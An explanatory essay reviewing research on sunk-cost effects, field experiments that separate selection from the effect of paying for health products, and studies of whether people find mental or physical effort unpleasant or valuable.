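Animals also persist after investing effort, which makes it less likely that principles about waste or a wish to appear consistent fully explain the behavior, since pigeons presumably have neither. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that had learned that a green light required 30 pecks for food and a red light only 10. After 10 pecks at the green light, for example, they could finish the remaining 20 or switch to red and make 10. They generally stayed with green. The experimenters decided when to offer the switch, so the comparison doesn't depend on which birds had chosen to persist. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* reports persistence in monkeys as well.

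They may just tend to carry on with what they are doing, and people may have the same tendency. In *Building momentum* (2025), people could switch goals and keep the progress they had made on the first, so switching wasted much less, but they still stuck with their goals for too long. Some of what looks like an effect of past costs could therefore be a general reluctance to switch.

### When persisting makes sense

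People often don't know exactly what lies ahead, and they can then learn something useful from what they have already spent. Economists usually call it a mistake to let past costs influence a choice, and that rule is sound for someone who does know exactly what lies ahead.

Redish and colleagues give the example of a runner near the end of a marathon. She is exhausted, and the pain of the next few kilometres is much more vivid than the satisfaction of finishing. If she weighs the two then, she may well stop and regret it the next day. Her months of training are evidence that she thought the race worthwhile when she was rested and had time to consider it. By treating that effort as a reason to go on, she can use her earlier judgement to correct her present one, much as Cushman thinks people can learn from their own actions.

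Treating past effort as a reason to continue can also work as a commitment. A doctoral thesis takes years, and almost every student goes through months when quitting looks attractive. A student who reconsidered from scratch in each bad month might never finish anything that takes longer than a month, even if finishing would be best by her own standards. Reluctance to waste past work keeps people from abandoning long projects in a passing mood, though it sometimes also keeps them working on bad ones.

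Both arguments depend on how the cost arose. The runner can learn something from her months of training only if she chose to train and knew roughly what a marathon involved. She can learn much less from them if her employer signed her up, or if she has since found out that running is damaging her knee. In the tent scenario, the $80,000 shows only that the project looked promising before the rival's tent appeared.

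Laboratory scenarios tend to remove the conditions that make past costs informative. In ordinary life, someone who paid twice as much for one ski trip as for another probably had a reason to expect a better weekend, so favouring the expensive trip isn't a bad rule. But the scenario stipulates that she will enjoy the cheaper trip more. Choosing the expensive one is then a mistake, though she may be following a rule that usually works.

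## Field experiments that separate caring more from having paid more

Population Services International, a charity that sells subsidised health products in poor countries, argued in 2006 that when products are free "the recipient often does not value them or even use them". Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use*, quote this claim and give two reasons it could be true. A higher price may select buyers who would use the product anyway, or it may produce a sunk-cost effect. Sales records can't separate the two, since both predict that people who buy at higher prices use the product more. Ashraf and colleagues separated the two effects with an experiment in Zambia, published in a journal in 2010.

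### Two prices for one sale

The seller first offers each person the product at a random price. Anyone who accepts then gets a surprise discount, also random, and pays less than she agreed to. A few weeks later, researchers return to see whether she is using the product.

The price a buyer accepted partly reflects how much she wanted the product, but the price she paid doesn't, because it was set at random after she had decided. Comparing buyers who accepted different prices but paid the same amount therefore shows selection, while comparing buyers who accepted the same price but paid different amounts shows the effect of paying.

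In an invented example, a seller offers a water filter at €4 or €8, and buyers end up paying €1 or €3. The table gives the share of buyers using the filter a month later.

| Price accepted (invented figures) | Paid €1 | Paid €3 |
|---|---|---|
| €4 | 50% | 55% |
| €8 | 70% | 75% |

Use rises by 20 percentage points down each column, although everyone in a column paid the same price. This could happen if half the buyers at €4 are keen households that would also have paid €8, and the other half are lukewarm households that would not. If 70 per cent of keen households and 30 per cent of lukewarm ones use a filter that cost them €1, average use is 50 per cent among the buyers at €4. It is 70 per cent among the buyers at €8, because they are all keen.

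Across either row, use rises by 5 points, or 2.5 points for each extra euro paid. If a shop charged €4 one month and €8 the next, with no discounts, use would rise by 30 points. The shop would see only this total, of which 20 points would come from selection and 10 from the extra €4 paid.

The discount has to be a real surprise, or people who would never pay €8 might accept that price in the hope of paying less. It also has to have no effect of its own. Suppose each euro of the accepted price adds *a* points to use through selection, each euro paid adds *b*, and each euro of discount adds *c*, perhaps because people feel grateful. The discount is the accepted price minus the price paid, so

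use = constant + *a* × accepted + *b* × paid + *c* × (accepted − paid)

= constant + (*a* + *c*) × accepted + (*b* − *c*) × paid.

The experiment measures *a* + *c* and *b* − *c*, which are 5 and 2.5 in the table. If there is no gratitude, *c* is 0, so *a* is 5 and *b* is 2.5. But the experiment would give the same results if *a* were 4, *b* were 3.5 and *c* were 1. Gratitude would make selection look larger than it is and the effect of paying look smaller.

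People might also feel bound by the price they agreed to, even if they then paid less. This would look like selection in the results.

### Water disinfectant in Zambia

Ashraf and colleagues tested the design in 2006 with Clorin, a bleach solution that makes water safe to drink. Sellers offered a bottle to each of 1,004 households in low-income areas of Lusaka, at prices from 300 to 800 kwacha. Shops charged around 800 kwacha, about 25 US cents. Nearly 80 per cent of households bought at 300 kwacha and about half at 800.

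Each buyer then opened a sealed envelope containing a coupon, which took at least 100 kwacha off the price and made the bottle free for about 40 per cent of households. She counted out only the reduced amount and wrote it on a receipt, so that she would notice what she had actually paid. About two weeks later, researchers asked 546 of the buyers whether their drinking water currently contained Clorin, and tested the water for chlorine. By either measure, a little over half were using it.

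| Change in use, in percentage points (95 per cent interval) | Buyers' own reports | Chlorine in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a price 100 kwacha higher, for the same price paid | +3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) | +3.2 (0.3 to 6.2) |
| Paying 100 kwacha more, for the same price accepted | +1.0 (−1.6 to 3.6) | −0.7 (−3.3 to 1.9) |
| Paying something instead of nothing, for the same price accepted | +5.7 (−3.0 to 14.3) | +3.2 (−5.4 to 11.8) |

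Buyers who agreed to pay higher prices used Clorin more, and controlling for age, schooling, wealth and similar characteristics reduced the estimates by only about a tenth. Willingness to pay therefore predicted use mostly for reasons that these characteristics didn't capture.

Paying more had no clear effect. The evidence that selection occurred is stronger than the evidence that it outweighed the effect of paying, because both estimates are uncertain. When Ashraf and colleagues compared the two directly, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23 for the reports and 0.07 for the water tests). The trial also does not rule out a moderate difference between paying something and paying nothing.

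The results for households that already had Clorin at home help to rule out the idea that buyers felt bound by the price they had accepted. Many of these households had presumably bought it before at ordinary prices, so accepting a high price from the seller revealed little new about them. Selection should therefore largely disappear in this group, but a sense of being bound should remain. Buyers who accepted a higher price did not report more use among the 117 who had Clorin at home (−2.9 points per 100 kwacha, interval −8.5 to 2.8), but they did among the 429 who had none (5.1 points, interval 1.8 to 8.4). The first group is small, but the pattern fits selection better than a sense of being bound.

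Even a good measure of use can miss what a buyer wanted the product for. A household that bought Clorin to bleach its sheets counted as a non-user. In later interviews with 49 women who used Clorin, 61 per cent said they used it for something other than drinking water.

### Bed nets in Kenya

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing*, applied the design to insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. They randomly assigned 16 prenatal clinics in western Kenya to give the nets away or to sell them for 10, 20 or 40 shillings (40 shillings was about 60 US cents). Nearly every woman took a free net, but only about 40 per cent bought one at 40 shillings.

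Researchers later visited 226 of the women who had a net. Of these women, 62 per cent said they were using it, and the researchers saw 57 per cent of the nets hanging. Use was 4 percentage points higher for each additional 10 shillings in the clinic's price, with an interval from −4 to 12. This comparison combines selection with the effect of paying and does not clearly show either one.

To isolate the effect of paying, Cohen and Dupas surprised some women with a lottery that could lower the price of their net after they had put their money on the counter. Among the 132 women in this analysis, net use was 3 percentage points lower for each additional 10 shillings paid (interval −16 to 10). Women who paid something and women who got their net free used it about equally often, but the true difference could be around 20 points in either direction. This is weak evidence that paying has no effect,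 though a very large effect is unlikely.

The higher price didn't clearly select women who would use the net more, perhaps partly because many women who wanted a net couldn't find the cash. The 28 women in the clinic survey who bought at 40 shillings were more likely to be able to read Swahili than women at comparison clinics, and those who took transport had paid more for it. Greater anaemia would have been a sign of greater exposure to malaria, but the buyers were no more anaemic than the comparison women. A woman may therefore refuse to buy a net only because she is poor.

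*Subsidies for Health Products*, a review from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports similar findings on use after purchase for rubber shoes, soap and vitamins in Kenya, Uganda, Guatemala and India. Demand fell sharply as prices rose, but people used the products whatever they had paid.

### Theatre seats and cars

The best-known field evidence that paying increases use comes from Arkes and Blumer, who studied the first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre in 1982. After asking for a ticket, each person was randomly assigned to pay the normal $15, get $2 off or get $7 off. Everyone had decided to buy before hearing of a discount, so selection can't explain a difference between the groups.

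Over the first five plays, the 18 people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for the 19 with the small discount and 3.29 for the 17 with the large one. (Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought as couples.) Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not reliable.

The early difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores evidence in the opposite direction. A $2 discount lowered attendance by about a fifth, but a $7 discount lowered it no further. If people go to the theatre to avoid wasting money, those who paid $8 should have gone less than those who paid $13. Getting any discount may have reduced attendance, for example by making the season seem less valuable. The Zambian trial avoided this problem by giving every buyer some discount.

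That trial was also a much larger test of the same idea, and it found no clear effect. *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (Ho, Png and Reza, 2017) mentions another experiment that supports Arkes and Blumer, in which Just and Wansink gave some diners a discount at an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant and found that they ate less. Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had misreported data in some of his research, so others would need to repeat this result before it could be treated as strong evidence.

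Ho and colleagues studied a far larger purchase, new cars in Singapore. Buyers must pay a registration fee and obtain a certificate, which the government auctions in limited numbers. Owners who scrap or export the car get only part of this money back. The part they lose as soon as they buy the car averaged about 17,000 Singapore dollars for the 8,264 cars in the study, all of one brand and sold between 2000 and 2013. Dealers' service records showed how far each car had travelled.

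Ho and colleagues estimated that drivers whose sunk cost is 10 per cent higher drive about 0.5 per cent more (interval 0.2 to 0.8). By this estimate, the rise in sunk costs between 2009 and 2013 increased driving by 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6 per cent.

Nobody in Singapore got a surprise discount, so the people who faced higher prices were also the people who had accepted them. A small selection effect could produce a difference of this size. If a price rise puts off one in ten would-be buyers, and they would have driven half as much as everyone else, average driving per car rises by about 5 per cent.

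Ho and colleagues therefore analysed how each car's use changed, which removes any constant difference between keen and reluctant drivers. They found that driving fell faster in cars with higher sunk costs, as expected if people gradually stop thinking about what they paid. This approach assumes that people who buy at high prices would not have cut back faster for other reasons. Someone might buy at a bad time because a new job requires long drives, then drive less when the job changes. Ho and colleagues tested for this and two other forms of selection and rejected all three. They also found an effect of sunk costs in Hong Kong. The result is plausible, but a random discount would also have dealt with forms of selection they did not test for.

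### When the price is an errand

*Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism* (Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of supplying chlorine for drinking water to 1,118 parents of young children in western Kenya. Some parents had to pay a subsidised price, some got the chlorine free, and some had to make the effort to redeem vouchers for free chlorine each month.

The errand of redeeming a voucher screened out 88 per cent of the households that would have accepted free chlorine without using it, but few that would have used it. These findings come from *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty.

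The trial did not include the effort equivalent of a surprise discount, so it can't fully separate selection from the effect of having made the trip. The total number of users is still some evidence. Suppose 100 households get chlorine at no effort and 40 use it, while another 100 get vouchers, 45 redeem them and 38 use the chlorine. These figures are invented, but they match the 88 per cent, because the number of idle owners falls from 60 to 7. The share of owners who use their chlorine rises from 40 to 84 per cent, but the number of users does not rise. If fetching the chlorine had turned many idle owners into users, the total should have risen, unless the trip put off just as many people who would otherwise have used it.

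Monthly vouchers also require effort in later months. Parents who dislike the taste of chlorine can stop fetching it, so those still redeeming vouchers after several months are increasingly the ones who use the chlorine.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by asking people to queue for an hour, then letting a random half of those who agreed go straight to the front. Both groups would have agreed to the same wait, but only one would have to go through with it. Less keen people would be more likely to leave the queue, so the researchers would also have to give the product to those who left and include them in the comparison.

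Until someone runs such a test, the money trials are only a rough guide to effort. In the laboratory scenario about a rocket engine, time already spent influenced people at least as much as money did, which is some reason to expect similar results. But no Zambian buyer paid more than about 22 US cents. If hardship adds value because it is unpleasant, as within-trial contrast implies, these payments were too mild to show it. The trials also measured use, and a person can value chlorine more without putting more of it in her water.

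For small sums of money, the Zambian trial gives the most direct comparison. If its estimates hold across the whole range of prices, accepting a price of 800 kwacha instead of 300 is associated with about 19 points more reported use, while actually paying 500 kwacha more adds about 5. In the water tests, these figures are 16 and −4. An effect of paying as small as the one in Singapore could easily have gone undetected in Zambia. Even so, when people who paid slightly more for a product use it more, most of the difference is probably due to selection, and the voucher results suggest the same for a modest errand.

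## Choosing effort for its own sake

A parent who makes a monthly trip for free chlorine presumably wants the chlorine. Someone who does a hard crossword on the train has no use for a finished crossword, and she could have picked an easier one. If she likes the effort itself, an onlooker who assumes that people exert themselves only for a reward will think she wants something she doesn't. But the largest body of evidence on how mental effort feels suggests that people dislike it.

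### How mental effort feels

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, from sorting sounds to flying simulated fighter missions. After each task, people filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire usually scored from 0 to 100. On one item they rated how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance, and on another how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

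For each extra point of effort, frustration rose by 0.85 points on average (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.96). A task that averages 60 for effort should therefore average about 17 points more frustration than one that averages 40. Average frustration was 34.6, so most of the tasks were not very unpleasant.

David and colleagues also tested whether 15 characteristics of the tasks or the people changed this relationship. They expected it to be weaker among university graduates, whom teachers and employers have presumably rewarded for thinking, and in tasks that gave people feedback or let them make their own decisions. Of the 15 characteristics, only region made a detectable difference. The link between effort and frustration was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, though still clear. Asian schooling may teach people to mind effort less, or the questionnaire's words may have different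 connotations in translation. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested so many characteristics.

The analysis compares the average ratings of whole groups, so it doesn't show that any one person feels worse when trying harder. It also doesn't show that effort causes the bad feelings. People fail more often at hard tasks, and failing is annoying. They may also infer from their annoyance that they worked hard. The questionnaire has no item on enjoyment, so a chess player who found a problem both frustrating and enjoyable would count only as frustrated.

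Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, add that the effort item measures how difficult a task was rather than how intensely someone was thinking. They also doubt that the tasks included any thinking that people had started of their own accord. Theories of intrinsic motivation expect effort to be pleasant in that kind of thinking, such as doing the crossword on the train.

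Another problem is that only 11 of the 358 tasks paid people according to their performance. In most of the others, participants got a fixed sum or did the task as part of their job, so a harder task meant more work for the same reward. David and colleagues acknowledge that people may have resented this imbalance more than the effort itself.

### Effort or nothing

If people avoid effort, they should be happy to do nothing. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2023) tested this prediction in 12 experiments in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* Participants chose repeatedly between two on-screen decks of cards. One deck gave them a mental task, and the other usually gave them ten seconds of a white screen with the words "do nothing". Some tasks involved adding a number to each of four digits. In the Stroop task, participants had to pick the colour of the letters in a colour word,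 such as "red" written in green.

| Effortful option | Alternative | Share of choices for the effortful option |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 to each digit | Adding 1 (pilot study) | 39% |
| Adding 3 to each digit | Doing nothing | 60%, 58% |
| Adding 1 to each digit | Doing nothing | 50%, 49%, 46% |
| Adding a number that varied from 1 to 4 | Doing nothing | 55% |
| Stroop task, online | Doing nothing | 54% |
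| Stroop task, in the laboratory | Doing nothing | 40% |
| Stroop task | Watching the computer do it | 63%, 67% |
| Counting pictures | Looking at the same pictures | 59%, 51% |

Across the 12 experiments, people chose effort slightly more often than chance, by 0.21 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.41). However, Wu and colleagues excluded 780 people who admitted doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones. Some of them may have chosen the empty deck to get time for their phones. When everyone was included, there was no preference either way. It is safer to conclude that people didn't avoid effort when the alternative was idleness.

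They also became less willing to choose effort, with the odds of choosing the task falling by about 1 per cent with each choice. Someone who began by choosing it 60 per cent of the time would choose it about 50 per cent of the time after 40 choices. In the laboratory experiment, people were indifferent over the first 40 choices and only later preferred to avoid the Stroop task.

Boredom could explain some of these choices, but not the choices about sums. Participants usually rated doing nothing as much more boring than the task. In the laboratory, where they avoided the Stroop task, they found it nearly as boring as doing nothing. But adding 1 relieved boredom at least as much as adding 3 did, yet people preferred only the harder sum to doing nothing.

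No single ranking of the three options fits the results for the sums. People preferred adding 1 to adding 3, and adding 3 to doing nothing, but they did not prefer adding 1 to doing nothing. Different people made each comparison, so this pattern needn't mean that anyone was inconsistent. The appeal of a hard sum may also depend on the alternative. The extra work might seem pointless when an easier sum is available, but at least engaging when the alternative is a blank screen.

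Wu and colleagues tested whether participants chose effort because they felt they ought to work for their pay. They randomly gave some people 50 per cent more money, which made no detectable difference to their choices. People who tended to present themselves favourably didn't choose effort reliably more often either.

### Suffering for a cause

Effort can also make a good cause more attractive. In 2013, the psychologists Christopher Olivola and Eldar Shafir described the martyrdom effect, in which people give more to a cause when giving involves pain or exertion. Their participants were willing to donate more when they expected to suffer to raise the money than when they expected raising it to be easy and pleasant. The effect also appeared in a laboratory experiment with real money and real pain. It was strongest for causes concerned with human suffering, and seemed to arise partly because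 people found a painful contribution more meaningful.

The donors decided what to give before they had suffered, so this is a gain in prospective value, and dissonance about past suffering can't explain it. A larger donation for a charity run than for a charity picnic shows that people value the cause more when they have to run, but it doesn't show that they would rather run. Someone might give $30 if she has to run and $20 if she gets a picnic, and still sign up for the picnic when she can choose.

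### Teaching people to seek effort

According to psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, hard work takes on some of the appeal of the rewards that follow it, much as money appeals to people because of what it has bought them. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for a reward, while another five had to do so only once. The rats that had run more then worked harder at a new task, pressing a lever.

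Five rats per group is a very small sample, and the result shows only that the rats pressed more, not that they had come to like pressing. *Training Willpower* describes the theory in a way that also allows another reading, in which the feeling of effort leads the animal to expect a large reward, so a rat that presses hard is still working for food.

In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) had 121 people spend 15 minutes in a laboratory on a memory task with three levels of difficulty, and paid them between 1 and 60 cents after each block. For half of them, the amount depended on how hard they were working, measured by the delay between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment the heart pushes out blood. This delay gets shorter as people exert themselves. The other half got random amounts. None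 of the participants knew how the experimenters set the payments. The experimenters then told them that the rewards had stopped.

Everyone then chose among five difficulty levels for a series of maths problems, knowing that they would get neither money nor feedback. People whose effort had earned them more chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This difference is statistically significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at maths (*p* = 0.029), but not quite without the adjustment (*p* = 0.055).

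The gap between the groups did not appear to narrow over the roughly 50 choices, as it might have if people had still partly expected to be paid. However, the trained group did not exert themselves more than the others on problems of the same difficulty. If training had made them like exertion, they might have tried harder on each problem, though perhaps the problems left little room for extra effort.

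Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments. They couldn't measure heartbeats, so they paid the trained group more for harder blocks of the memory task.

| Online experiment | Participants | Share of remaining variation in difficulty choices that training explained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 1.3% | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04% | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 2.1% | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 1.1% | 0.10 |
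| 2e | 500 | 2.0% | 0.001 |

Only two of the five results are statistically significant individually, but the combined effect is significant. Mixed results are to be expected from a real but small effect with samples of about 240, so the three nonsignificant results are only weak evidence against it. The effect is perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation after a 15-minute training session.

According to *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy*, Lin, Westbrook and colleagues (2024) paid some people for choosing difficult tasks and others for performing well. The comparison is useful because rewards for performance also give people a reason to try hard. Lin and colleagues found only limited evidence that rewarding effort made people choose harder versions of the same task after the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that the change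 carried over to a different task.

Working hard without being rewarded for it may not be enough to make people value effort more. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026) found no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, how their brains responded during exertion, or how hard they chose to work on another task. The trained students valued physical effort more than the comparison group, but they already had before the training began. A survey of people who exercise would have found the same difference, which might easily have been mistaken for an effect of the exercise.

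Even if training makes people choose effort, they may not enjoy it. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) studied the faces of 194 people before, during and after mental effort, and concluded that cognitive challenges can trigger physical signs of pleasure. But a person's face can't show whether they are pleased with the exertion or with how the task is going. Feelings and exertion can also change separately. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who got feedback as they completed parts of a task found their effort more rewarding but did not report exerting more.

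### Who likes effort

People completing the need for cognition scale rate how far they agree with statements such as "I find satisfaction in deliberating hard and for long hours." In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, people with higher scores chose effort over idleness more often, but the correlation was only 0.16, so the scores accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in choices. Scores on a separate questionnaire about finding effort meaningful had an even weaker correlation with choices (0.08).

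The scale may not measure how much people enjoy effort. Another of its statements is about enjoying tasks that involve "coming up with new solutions to problems", but a person can enjoy finding solutions without enjoying the search. David and colleagues suggest that people with high scores care more about mastery, or achieve it more often because they are good at thinking, and that they may find the thinking as unpleasant as everyone else does.

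*Because it is fun!* (2026) measured people's beliefs about effort more directly. Across five studies with 2,338 people, participants did not generally see effort as unpleasant, and some tended to believe it is enjoyable. Those who did chose harder arithmetic problems, had better school grades, and showed cardiac signs of greater exertion.

A correlation between enjoying effort and grades could mean that good students enjoy effort because it usually works for them. But some participants were led to believe that effort is enjoyable or unpleasant, and this belief also predicted the difficulty of the problems they chose, so past success can't be the whole explanation. These participants may still have chosen problems out of politeness, since people who have just heard that effort is fun can guess which problems the experimenter expects them to choose.

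These beliefs seem to contradict the frustration that David and colleagues found, perhaps because the two measures cover different things. People thinking about effort in general may have in mind gardening or running a half-marathon, while the workload questionnaire is about a task that a researcher has just given them.

A person who likes one kind of effort may not like another. In *On the specifics of valuing effort*, Wolff, Stähler and colleagues (2024) asked 299 online workers to choose between imaginary combinations of mental and physical effort, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One option might involve a lot of thinking and little movement, and the other the reverse. The researchers added up each person's choices to tell whether that person wanted more or less of each kind. People with a high need for cognition preferred more mental effort, and people who said they valued physical effort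 preferred more physical effort.

Wolff and colleagues also surveyed 300 schoolchildren, who averaged about 15 years old. Those who valued mental effort had better grades in maths but not in sports, and the reverse was true of those who valued physical effort. Each group was also less bored in its own subject. The pattern might reflect ability, because children tend to like what they do well. Either way, knowing that someone enjoys physical effort is little help in predicting whether they enjoy mental effort.

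### Learning and play

People may look for difficulty because they learn from it. The student thesis *Balancing the cognitive effort balance* (2022) reports that research on flow, the state of being fully absorbed in an activity, finds that people like moderately challenging tasks more than easy or hard ones. If people simply liked effort, they should like the hard tasks best, as long as they were still trying.

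Information theory offers one way to see why moderate difficulty might appeal. The uncertainty that an attempt resolves is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of success and *H* is in bits. A crossword clue that someone has a 99 per cent chance of solving gives her only 0.08 bits, because she already knows how it will turn out. A clue with a 90 per cent chance gives 0.47 bits, and one with an even chance gives a full bit. When her chance falls to 1 per cent, the figure is back at 0.08. A person who wanted to find out what she can do would therefore avoid both extremes, whatever she thought of effort.

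Such a person would also lose interest as she got used to a task. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why their participants increasingly chose to do nothing. At first, the sums or colour words let people learn how well they could do and correct their expectations, but after dozens of rounds they had little left to learn.

Young children work hard at things they can't yet do. *To try or not to try*, from the International Congress of Infant Studies, gives the example of an eight-month-old who keeps trying to crawl forward and keeps moving backward. The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds also take on work they know how to avoid. The children took routes that required more effort than necessary when fetching or searching for things in play, but acted efficiently when they had a practical reason to get something.

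The children's efficiency in practical tasks shows that they could tell which route was easier and usually cared about taking it. In play, they seem to have wanted something other than the object at the end. Chu and Schulz suggest that inventing and solving arbitrary problems helps children learn in the long run. That may be why play evolved, but a child who hops to the door when she could walk needn't be trying to learn and may just like hopping.

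### Effort or what comes with it

David and colleagues think that people play chess "despite the effort, not because of it." On this view, a player weighs the pleasures of winning and feeling competent against the unpleasantness of thinking, and plays when the pleasures are greater. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that people choose some activities because they take effort. A chess player would surely refuse to let a computer find every move for her, although she would win more and think less. Her refusal wouldn't settle which view is right, because winning with the computer's help would no longer show that she was any good.

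Part of the dispute is over what "effort" means. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone who makes herself read a difficult book for her book club when she would rather watch television. Half an hour later, she can hardly put it down, and reading no longer feels like an effort. If effort means the feeling of strain, she is no longer making an effort, and enjoyable effort is close to a contradiction. If it means intensifying mental activity to achieve an outcome, she may be making more effort than before and enjoying it. David and colleagues measured something nearer to strain, which partly explains why their results showed so little pleasure in effort.

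André and colleagues' wasted-effort view lies between these two. In their view, effort is a neutral cost, neither unpleasant nor rewarding in itself. In Neuroscience News, André cites findings that ten-month-olds try harder at a problem after watching an adult persevere, and that busy people are happier than idle ones even when they had no choice about being busy. She thinks effort becomes truly unpleasant when the brain is short of dopamine, a chemical that helps drive people towards rewards.

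This view can account for much of the evidence that people dislike effort. The people in the workload studies mostly earned nothing extra for working harder, so they may have disliked wasting effort. The view also fits an experiment that David and colleagues describe, in which people's hearts worked harder as a task became more difficult but not when the task was impossible. A person who loved exertion for its own sake might have kept trying.

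The wasted-effort view is hard to test because it can explain almost any choice. Its supporters can say that children who take a detour learn something from it, and that children who take the short way would have found the detour a waste. To test the view, researchers would have to measure what people get out of an activity separately from whether they choose it. The infant findings don't help much here, because trying harder after watching an adult shows that infants are willing to make an effort, but not how it feels to them.

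A decisive experiment would change the effort and leave everything else the same. Suppose people ride an exercise bike through a filmed landscape while a hidden motor does a varying share of the pedalling. The speed and scenery are the same at every motor setting. On some rides, the riders see the whole distance credited to them on the screen, and on others they see half credited to the motor. They say how they feel during each ride and later choose which one to repeat.

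If people enjoy exertion itself, they should choose heavier pedalling whatever the screen shows. If they want to feel competent, they should choose the rides that earned them full credit and, among those, the lighter pedalling. People who treat effort as a neutral cost would make the same choices as people who dislike it, because both would want to avoid the work. Researchers could distinguish them only by asking how they felt, and would have to ask before the riders learned that an easier setting existed. Even then, a rider with aching legs might give herself more credit than the screen showed. The answer also might not apply to mental effort, since people who value one kind of effort don't necessarily value the other.

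An observer who sees only a person's choices often doesn't need to know whether she takes pleasure in effort, or why. In the stair example, the net cost of each stair to the climber is its cost, *k*, minus the pleasure she takes in it, *r*. If *k* is 0.05 zloty and *r* is 0.03, the net cost is 0.02 zloty. She would accept and refuse exactly the same offers if she took no pleasure in the stairs and each one cost her 0.02 zloty. Her choices would also be the same whether *r* stands for enjoying the exertion or for the pride that comes with it.

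The difference matters when someone separates the effort from what usually comes with it, for example by building a cable car to a summit that people used to reach only on foot. Hikers who climbed for the exercise can still walk up, but those who climbed for the pride of standing somewhere hard to reach may have to choose another mountain, because this summit is now easy to reach.

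## What people infer from someone else's effort

Psychologists have studied how people interpret one another's effort. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that from early childhood people assume that others weigh the reward they expect from an outcome against the cost of getting it. Observers can then infer what someone wants from what she does. The proposal describes how people think others decide, which may differ from how people actually decide.

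In the model, the utility *U* of a plan is its reward minus its cost, and the observer expects someone to choose it with a probability proportional to exp(*U*/κ). The larger κ is, the more often people choose badly. Suppose the observer thinks the woman is equally likely to value the mug at 10 or 20 zloty. Each stair costs her 0.05 zloty, κ is 5 zloty, and she can climb or walk away with nothing. If she climbs 270 stairs, the observer should raise the probability of the higher value from 50 to 70 per cent. If she climbs only 20, the probability should rise only to 53 per cent, because she would probably climb that far for either value. A refusal is more informative when the climb is short. Turning down 20 stairs lowers the probability to 13 per cent, while turning down 270 lowers it to 24 per cent.

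Young children seem to take effort into account when they infer what someone likes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but the children said it preferred crackers. Two-year-olds also consider effort when they judge character. When two puppets refused to help, the toddlers thought the one that found the task difficult was nicer than the one that could have helped easily.

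According to Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, observers assume by default that an action is costly and its outcome is rewarding. They consider whether a person enjoys the action itself only when this assumption can't explain her behavior. So when someone who enjoys climbing stairs wins a mug by doing it, observers will tend to overestimate how much she likes mugs.

The simplest version of the model also assumes that effort doesn't change what someone wants. It assigns rewards to states of the world, such as having a mug, so two identical mugs are worth the same to a person even if she climbed 270 stairs for one and found the other on a bench. Observers who reasoned only in this way could not predict which mug she would keep.

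### Two identical rocks

In *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* (Howard, Sehl and colleagues, 2024), ninety American adults read about Pax, a character who had collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard to get, and could keep only one. They predicted which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a six-year-old, a crawling baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the easy rock) to 7 (definitely the hard one).

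Participants expected the adult, more than any other agent, to keep the hard-won rock. They also expected the six-year-old and the robot to keep it, but not the baby or the animals. So adults seem to think that past effort can affect what someone wants, at least in some kinds of mind.

The participants also rated whether each agent could see actions as wasteful or regrettable, or situations as frustrating. The more a participant thought an agent could recognise waste, the more likely they thought it was to keep the hard-won rock (an average correlation of 0.46). The correlation was about the same for regret (0.44) and somewhat lower for frustration (0.32). Participants can't have thought regret was essential, though, because they strongly denied that a robot could feel it.

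In a second experiment, 220 people read either the same story or one in which Pax had not yet fetched a rock and could keep only one. When the effort was still to come, participants thought babies and chickens would be more likely than adults to choose the easy rock. They apparently think that being sensitive to past costs differs from avoiding future ones and requires a more sophisticated mind.

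It is less clear that people connect past costs specifically with waste. In the second experiment, predictions about the rocks already collected correlated with ratings of the agents' ability to recognise waste (0.48), but nearly as well with ratings of their ability to anticipate the future (0.43) and remember the past (0.38). People may simply have answered every question according to how intelligent they thought each agent was. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that a common factor could explain both the predictions and the ability ratings.

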